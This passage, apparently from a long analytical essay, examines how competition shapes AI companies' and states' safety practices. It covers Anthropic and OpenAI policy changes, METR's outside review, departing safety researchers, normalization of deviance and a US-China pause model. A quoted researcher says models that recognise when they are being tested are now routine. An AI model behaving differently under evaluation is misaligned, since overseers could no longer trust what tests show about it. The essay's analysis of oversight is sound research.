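Amodei describes another way competition can improve companies' practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism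 but replies that a company racing at the front leads others to race too.

Rules can spread from one company to another, and the clauses about rivals may have done so. Anthropic broadened its exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. OpenAI published its clause six months later, and Anthropic rebuilt its policy around the same idea in February 2026. This order fits the fear of a gradual slide, but it doesn't show that OpenAI copied anyone, since two companies with the same problem could easily have reached the same answer.

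### The first danger level under the new rules

In a share prospectus amended on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached the danger level for automated research under its new policy. A company reaches this level if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly because AI does much of the research. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

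Version 2.2 had a similar level, at which it required at least enough security to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Version 3.4 recommends security of roughly that strength for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep complete records of its AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish its findings. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions measure acceleration differently and the old footnote might have released Anthropic from the stricter duty.

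The announcement fits Williams and Freund's point about the old incentive to stay silent, since Anthropic declared a danger level soon after doing so became less burdensome. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to warn investors about risks.

Anthropic's promise about what it will do if it is clearly ahead could still require a delay. The promise applies only if Anthropic has a model that has crossed this level, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It is uncertain whether the November decision meets the first condition, because Anthropic didn't tie the decision to a particular model. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the level. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. Later that month, it postponed its next big training run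 by at least six weeks, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*.

Under the second condition, Anthropic's promise binds it when it is far ahead of its rivals and lapses when a rival is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead takes good precautions anyway, and the danger is greatest in a close race, so the promise is weakest when it would matter most. Anthropic also judges for itself how close its rivals are, and it can carry on if it decides that one is close.

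### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI published its revised framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing. The Decoder described the reduction since GPT-4, released in 2023, as significant.

The race models predict shorter testing, but it has other possible causes. Better tools could let testers do the same work in less time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, because it now often updates models without retraining them fully. A company may also see less risk in a new model that differs little from one it has already examined. And managers may hurry to finish a project even when no competitor is near.

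Better tools and competition could both explain the shorter testing schedule. OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with rapid development, and competition may have helped make development rapid. The important question is whether the faster tests find as much as the slower ones did. The shorter schedule is consistent with competitive pressure, but establishing that pressure would require a record of which tests the staff had planned, which of them they dropped, and whether a launch date moved after a competitor's announcement.

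A company's motive is hard to infer from a change in its testing schedule. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of thorough testing from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well. This explanation is plausible and doesn't mention rivals, although the change looks like a reduction in testing.

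Anthropic made the other change in May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 protections into effect. It decided that these protections needn't stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, or from the model itself, so a few employees with access hardly affected the risk. This too is a changed estimate of risk, and it may be correct. But a company that wanted to launch on time would have welcomed the same conclusion, and the timing doesn't show whether the risk estimate or the launch schedule led to the change.

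### What outside evaluators could see

Outsiders can judge a company's tests only if the company gives them time and access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR saw test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, and interviewed the company's researchers. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, and it found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

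The public learned more because of this access. Anthropic had written in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR read the full version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. The public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the number was to two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its danger level by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

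METR's findings appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date in question and five days before Anthropic announced that it had reached the level. An outside check that takes this long can't affect launches that happen before it is finished. Competition may not be the reason for the delay, because regular outside review is new and Anthropic treats it as an experiment.

The role of rivals is much clearer in what Anthropic kept secret. Its redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, among other things, and the November decision was based partly on expectations about future models. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the information was commercially sensitive and because it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. A company that cared only about profit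 would have withheld the same information for the first reason alone. Either way, Anthropic would have had little reason to hide it if it had no competitors.

Secrecy also means that fewer employees can check Anthropic's reasoning. The company used to promise unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 people, and the others get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Yet it relies on the employees who see the full text to object if the public version is misleading.

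Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of all or part of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may stay private. It also requires a full, public review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and redactions keep the public from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic must then show every section to at least one outside reviewer, withholding only what the law prevents it from sharing or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights.

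## How competition can change what organisations value

When Anthropic dropped its firm pledge to pause, it said it still wanted the whole industry to be careful. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change reflects new circumstances or new values, because three processes can produce it.

Under constraint, people care about safety as much as before but act on it less, because doing so now puts them at a greater disadvantage to competitors. Under selection, nobody changes their mind, but people and companies that care less about safety gain influence, while those that care more leave or shrink. Under drift, the people who stay come to care less about safety, or to accept dangers they would once have refused.

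The choice of remedy depends on whether the problem is constraint, selection or drift. A common rule that made every competitor wait would quickly undo constraint, because careful people could then act as they had wanted to all along. It would do less about selection or drift, because the people applying the rule would see little point in it.

### Telling the processes apart

A company could check whether competition is changing its staff's values or beliefs by asking them two questions every year. Would they delay a launch by a month to finish a safety test if rivals went ahead? Would they do so if rivals had to wait too? If competition only constrains their choices, few say yes to the first question but many keep saying yes to the second. If support falls on the second question too, their values or beliefs have changed.

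The next step is to compare the people who stayed with those who left or joined. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 researchers would wait if rivals had to wait too, and that two years later, after 40 people have left and 40 have joined, only 45 of 100 would. Of those who left, 27 would have waited, but only 15 of the newcomers would, so selection explains 12 points of the 15-point drop. Among the 60 who stayed, the number fell from 33 to 30, so drift explains the other three. The same calculation works for an industry if companies replace researchers and each is weighted by its computing power.

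People may also want fewer tests for a good reason, such as strong evidence that AI systems are less dangerous than they feared. The survey would therefore have to ask people how dangerous they think the next system is, and somebody would have to check whether the evidence justified any change in their answers. Attributing the fall to competition would also require a comparison with teams that build similar systems but have no close rival.

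No frontier developer appears to have published a repeated survey of this kind. Most available evidence comes from public statements, many by people who had just resigned.

### Values that cost too much to keep

Dafoe argued in 2020 that cutting safety to win a race is one case of a general pattern. If keeping any human value makes an actor less competitive, intense competition gives that actor a reason to sacrifice it. In this process, called value erosion, people lose something they care about because those who give it up outcompete those who keep it. Dafoe named privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible current examples.

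One reader objected that privacy is a poor example, because governments, which face little direct competition, have done much of the damage, and because consumers have willingly traded privacy for cheaper or better services. Dafoe replied that stronger competition causes some actors to drop out because they can't keep up, and causes those who remain to put more into winning and less into other goods. The first effect is selection and the second is constraint, so his argument holds even if nobody's values change. Like his point about neglected safety, it applies only where there is a trade-off.

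In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that technology opens. He was answering an old argument that technology only opens the door and forces nobody to do anything. His main example is Japan. By his account, its Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how far Japan gave up firearms. In 1853 American steamships arrived and demonstrated their cannon, and after about 15 years of upheaval a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

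Competition between states didn't eliminate Japan. The selection took place inside the country, where the upheaval brought modernisers to power. The case also suggests that a value that puts a state at a disadvantage can last for generations if something protects the state from competition. Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that the sea gave Japan a freedom that a state on the Asian steppe would not have had. For an AI company, a long lead or patient investors might provide similar protection.

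Dafoe's argument leaves open whether people's attitudes change too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat this as a separate danger. They expect that where safety and growth conflict, reckless companies and countries will grow faster, which is selection. They add that more conscientious actors may become less conscientious in their attitudes to keep up, which is drift, but they don't explain how this would happen.

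They also acknowledge that competition has been a major force for human progress, because it lowers prices and favours useful ideas. But they worry about a future in which governments, economies and cultures can function without human participation. People might voluntarily, and for good reasons, hand one task after another to more competent AI systems, then find that they had given up their influence in the process.

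### How an accepted danger becomes normal

The best-known account of drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had largely followed the agency's own rules. She therefore rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

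The engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Their tests showed that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and a second ring served as a backup, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan describes a repeating cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged the increased risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the latest damage look normal, and that damage became the baseline for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

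Small steps of this kind add up. Suppose each review accepts damage up to a fifth worse than the worst already accepted. After eight reviews, the limit is 4.3 times the original.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the engineers' data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. After years of reviews that had found the joint acceptable, they in effect had to prove it was not.

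In Vaughan's account, pressure worked indirectly. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent and cheap flights, and keeping to the schedule had become so routine that people didn't see it as a trade-off against safety. They still cared about the crew, but they had come to regard more damage as normal. Asking them only how much they cared would not have revealed this change, so a good survey would also include questions about which specific test results should stop a launch.

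### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies release models repeatedly, on a schedule, after tests with ambiguous results. *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that models which recognise when somebody is testing them were once science fiction and are now "just a daily fact". His remark suggests that an alarming sign has become familiar, but not necessarily that companies have come to accept it. To show that they have normalised it, somebody would have to find an early review in which reviewers treated this behaviour as a reason to stop, and later reviews in which they let it pass.

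OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports his objection that this method inherently allows failures, which could become more serious as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Early release can also reveal problems while systems are still weak. But the method has something in common with Vaughan's cycle, and it becomes dangerous in the same way if a company treats the absence of a disaster so far as proof that its last release was safe enough.

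Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The shuttle's engineers had a written expectation that the rings would stay undamaged, but nobody designs a language model part by part, so there is often no standard against which to measure drift. Safety frameworks set such standards, but the companies that write them can also revise them. NASA was also not in a close race when it launched Challenger, so tight budgets and schedules can cause drift even without one. This makes it harder to attribute any drift at AI companies to competition.

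The biggest difference is in what people believed about the risk. NASA's managers thought it was acceptable. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI act as people intend), responded to Coxon's resignation by publicly agreeing with him about the danger. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is hard to tell whether he and his colleagues have grown used to the danger, because people can state a risk frankly and still stop reacting to it.

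### Why safety staff say they left

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sutskever also left, and at least eight others followed, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). According to press reports, the team never received the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

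Few employees who left earlier had complained in public, but their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Those shares often made up most of their pay.

Leike's complaint about priorities fits all three processes. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, gave a reason for quitting that points more clearly to selection. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she was concerned about how the company's culture had shifted since many pivotal colleagues left. If she was right, the loss of some careful people contributed to another leaving.

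Most of the later statements describe constraints on how people and companies act. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Steven Adler had left OpenAI. He called the race to build AGI a risky gamble and argued that even a company that wants to be responsible comes under pressure when others cut corners. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His words describe people who still have their values but struggle to act on them, though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

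Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week because of its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised that advertisers wouldn't influence the answers, but according to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that the incentives of the advertising business would lead the company to fail to keep such promises. Her fear is a prediction, and the pressure she describes comes from the need for revenue, which competition may increase but doesn't create.

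Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted the most attention. He trained models rather than working on safety, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului* reports that he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what the technology could mean for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway, because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

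According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, he also told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to require a reasonable pace. That is close to answering yes to the second survey question, which asks whether they would wait if rivals had to wait too. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, but it suggests that they have kept their values and that the race stops them from acting on them.

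Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared it would have to cut corners later. His account is therefore weak evidence of what competitive pressure has already done. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its technology, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

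Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he told readers of The Atlantic that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that this was next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. He thinks Silicon Valley lacks experience with dangerous technologies. If he is right, OpenAI may never have had the caution he finds lacking, in which case competition could not have eroded it.

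These statements come from an unrepresentative group. Satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying, and not everyone who leaves does so because of safety concerns. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. According to the post, the eight had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Their own values had apparently not changed, but a change in values would be hard to find among people who quit, because those whose standards had slipped would have had less reason to leave.

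### What a new company structure preserves

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, and in 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit controls the corporation. Financial need could explain these changes, because frontier AI requires more money than donors will give. But a new structure outlasts the pressure that produced it. Investors who bought shares will still expect a return if every rival slows down, so a company can behave as though its values had changed even if nobody in it thinks differently.

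Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that The Atlantic, drawing on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, argued in 2025 that the altruistic OpenAI "is gone, if it ever existed". The words "if it ever existed" matter because showing that a company's values have eroded requires a reliable record of what it valued at the start. A founding statement isn't such a record, since a young company that needs idealistic recruits has reason to sound idealistic.

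### Signs that concern has survived

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed an open letter asking for stricter rules and a slower pace. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection and drift have already removed most people who care. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced models, claims that concern tends to grow with seniority, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. If companies mostly promoted people who worried less, concern should shrink with seniority instead. However, Marks was describing how dangerous people think AI is, and a senior employee can be very worried and still vote to launch.

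Some researchers have also moved towards safety work. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, and Coxon followed two years later, hoping for more emphasis on safety. Former employees have founded AVERI, an organisation for independent audits of AI companies.

When a careful researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI becomes less careful and Anthropic more so, but the number of careful people in the industry stays the same. If the researcher leaves the industry altogether, as Coxon said he would, fewer careful people are involved when a company decides on a launch. Auditors and campaigners may make up for this from outside, but only if companies let them see enough or governments listen to them.

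### Are there enough companies for selection?

Selection usually needs many competitors and many rounds of competition. Frontier AI has a short history and only a handful of leading companies, none of which has failed because it was too careful. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 partly over concerns about safety, has become one of the leaders. On this evidence, selection between companies has had little effect so far on what they value.

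The objection is weaker as a forecast, because fast growth can have the same effect as many rounds of selection. If careful and careless companies each start with half of a market, and the careful ones grow by 10 percent a year and the careless ones by 20, the careful companies still have about 44 percent after three years. Their share takes 20 years to fall to 15 percent. If the careful companies instead double in size each year while the careless ones triple, the careful share falls to 23 percent in three years. Selection could work quickly in a young industry, provided that carelessness brings faster growth, which Anthropic's rise is a reason to doubt.

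The objection also has little bearing on selection inside companies, which have thousands of employees and frequently decide whom to hire and promote. Campbell's account concerns this kind of selection, which may take only a few years. Evidence is missing on whether careful people leave sooner or are promoted more slowly than their colleagues, though companies could calculate this from their own records.

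Dafoe offers another answer, which he calls vicarious selection. Managers can imagine how their company would fare if it kept a value that puts it at a disadvantage, and give the value up before any competitor forces them to. In the same way, engineers can reject a bad wing design by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without crashing an aeroplane. No company has to fail for values to be lost this way, so it can happen even when there are only a few companies.

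This restores support for the prediction that companies will behave less carefully, but it doesn't show that they will value safety less. Managers who give up a precaution because they expect to lose if they keep it are responding to pressure, and they may restore it once the threat has passed. Their decision also depends on their beliefs about rivals, which may be wrong. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead.

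## How rivalry between states adds to the pressure

Coxon's colleagues worried about China, which is a rival state as well as the home of rival companies. No authority above the United States and China can bind both to a common rule, so each has to guess what the other is building and how it would use a lead. These guesses can make both governments less careful than they would like to be.

### The security dilemma

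In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a state arms itself to be safe. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms as well, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a fight. In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones.

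Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so the bank can repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's power grid, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite in either case. The United States can call its limits on selling advanced chips to China defensive, since they keep powerful AI from a rival's army. But the same chips run hospital software and factory robots, so China can see the limits as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. If China then makes its own chips to secure its supply, the United States sees a rival escaping its control.

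Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each could go to war expecting to win. This could also happen if one had secretly broken into the other's networks, because the victim would not know how weak it was.

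Nobody knows how much of an advantage a lead in AI would give a state. Some analysts fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a small lead becomes overwhelming. The leader might then be able to destroy its rival's nuclear missiles before the rival could use them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, and others think that espionage would soon erase any advantage. But as Rendall and colleagues note, even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

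AI could also help keep the peace, for instance by monitoring arms control agreements. That benefit would probably come later than the pressure from rivalry, because states would first have to agree on what to monitor.

### How companies and governments push each other

Pressure can pass back and forth between companies and states, often starting when a company that opposes a limit on its work points to a foreign rival. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from US states' AI laws, and warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown how narrow America's lead was. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies have reason to argue this way whether or not they are right, because it makes a rule that costs them money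 look as if it helps China.

Some of their allies use the same argument. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a route to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

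A government that accepts the argument starts to fund and shield its developers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, set out to remove rules that slowed developers. It also told federal agencies to consider a U.S. state's AI regulations when awarding funding.

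President Trump defended this approach in September 2026, after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. In the middle of the month, he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September, he said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and that it was ahead of China "by at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Governments also protect their own developers by hindering foreign ones. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American developers' frontier AI. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*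 reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

The rival state then responds. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. In the longer run, China can stop depending on American suppliers. Trump acknowledged this on 20 November, saying China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

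China is harder to slow down from outside once it has its own advanced chips. American companies can then argue more plausibly, as they did originally, that any delay would lose the United States its lead. A claim that was exaggerated when companies first made it may become true because governments acted on it.

The documents illustrate each step, but they don't prove that one step caused the next. China set up a national fund for its chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. So the controls can't have created China's ambition, though they probably made it more urgent.

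The loop also meets resistance inside the American government. Before his November trip, Trump put off tougher chip limits, according to press reports cited by HeadTopics, and told reporters that nobody would want to "insult China" just before arriving there. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain chips. Companies also have different interests, since a chipmaker that wants Chinese customers gains from looser controls, while a developer that competes with Chinese models may gain from tighter ones.

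### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would pause for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced, a figure the researchers chose in light of expert surveys.

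When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much as if its capability had risen by 0.15. If the two are level and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

For level states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give each state the following expected payoffs.

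| Cost of catastrophe *C* | Both pause | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When *C* is 5, a state does better by matching its rival's choice, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

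Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state answers a pause with a pause if

*C* > 6.67*W*(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* > 5.67*W*(*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

For the level states in the table, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins.

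In the paper's formulas, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only luck, much as the inverse of decisiveness (*m*) does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The paper, though, describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. That doubt would not change the thresholds, because it would reduce the gains and the dangers of racing in the same proportion.

The model's pause is also less restrictive than a real moratorium. One state still wins the prize safely, so two evenly matched states that pause each expect half of it. If a pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, and each state valued that outcome at 0.5, a state that broke the pause would win for certain, and the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. States would therefore need to be more fearful than the paper's figures suggest to maintain a complete halt.

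Both states in the model also fear a catastrophe equally. If one state instead puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5, the less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state then races too, because racing gives it −0.33 and pausing alone gives it −0.43, although it would much rather that both paused.

Roussel and colleagues argue that *C*, the perceived cost of losing control of AI, is rising. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI of the same year. But the government's value of *C* is the one that matters, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation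 is a reason to look for other evidence that governments have grown more worried, though not a reason to doubt the algebra.

### When a wider lead makes the laggard reckless

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a larger lead over a bitter rival reportedly raises the risk.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas can produce a similar pattern. In an example where *C* is 2 and σ is 0.1, level states can settle into either a joint pause or a race, whether *W* is 0.4 or 1. The outcome depends on *W* once one state has enough of an advantage to win 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice. If *W* is 0.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, the laggard does best to pause too, and the danger disappears. If *W* is 1, the leader still pauses but the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent and creates a 5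 percent chance of catastrophe.

A race in which one state leads is safer than a race between evenly matched states, which has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, but more dangerous than a joint pause. The state that is behind takes the risk because it would probably lose if it were careful, and it expects losing to be ruinous. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore let American developers be more careful while giving China more reason to take risks. China would have less reason to do so if it believed it could live tolerably well with an American victory. An American president who says that whoever wins AI wins does little to encourage that belief.

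### Are the two states racing to the same goal?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this view, because its main targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI. One target is for uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027. If China mainly wants wider use of AI, an American company that hurries towards superintelligence to beat it would be taking a risk for very little benefit.

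However, Alibaba has named superintelligence as its goal, even though the Chinese government hasn't. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. American planners also can't rely on China's present goals, because the chips and data centres it builds for everyday uses could train frontier models if its leaders changed their minds.

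The more a state fears a catastrophe, the surer it should be that its rival is racing before it races too. In the table above, with *C* at 5, a state that races against a rival that pauses is 0.42 worse off than if it had paused, while a state that pauses against a rival that races is only about 0.11 worse off than if it had raced. A state should then pause unless it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival is racing. If *C* is 2, a 21 percent chance that the rival is racing is enough to justify racing. People who disagree about American policy may therefore agree about China's intentions and differ only about how dangerous AI is.

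What the United States does may also change China's goal. Rendall and colleagues warn against provoking a race that all humanity could lose. If they are right that China hasn't yet chosen to race, American policy could still influence that choice.

### Must a careful state stay ahead?

A common argument for speed is that somebody will build very powerful AI, so it is safer for the most careful state to build it first. The race models lend this some support, since a team that is far ahead can take more precautions than one with a rival just behind it. Trump puts more weight on leadership than on care, and said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

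But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, so a state that always needs a longer lead first gets no safety from the one it has. A year could make a large difference. In the takeoff model described earlier, a common rule that added 12 months cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Yet Trump claimed a lead of at least a year on the same day that he refused to slow down.

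Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race it started, and that racing could cause a war. They also stress that losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. Espionage weakens the argument further, because if China can steal American models, as Kratsios implies in his memo, an American developer that moves fast without protecting its models also speeds up China.

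Both states can also make the argument at once. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. A Chinese official could conclude that China is the careful state and has a duty to win. Speeches are poor evidence of how carefully either country builds AI, but if each government trusts only itself, both will hurry, as in the preemption model described earlier.

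A state has the strongest case for staying ahead if it is well in front, protects its models from theft, and commits in advance to using part of its lead for safety. In the autumn of 2026, the American government claimed to be well in front but refused to commit to slowing down.

### The dialogue of September 2026

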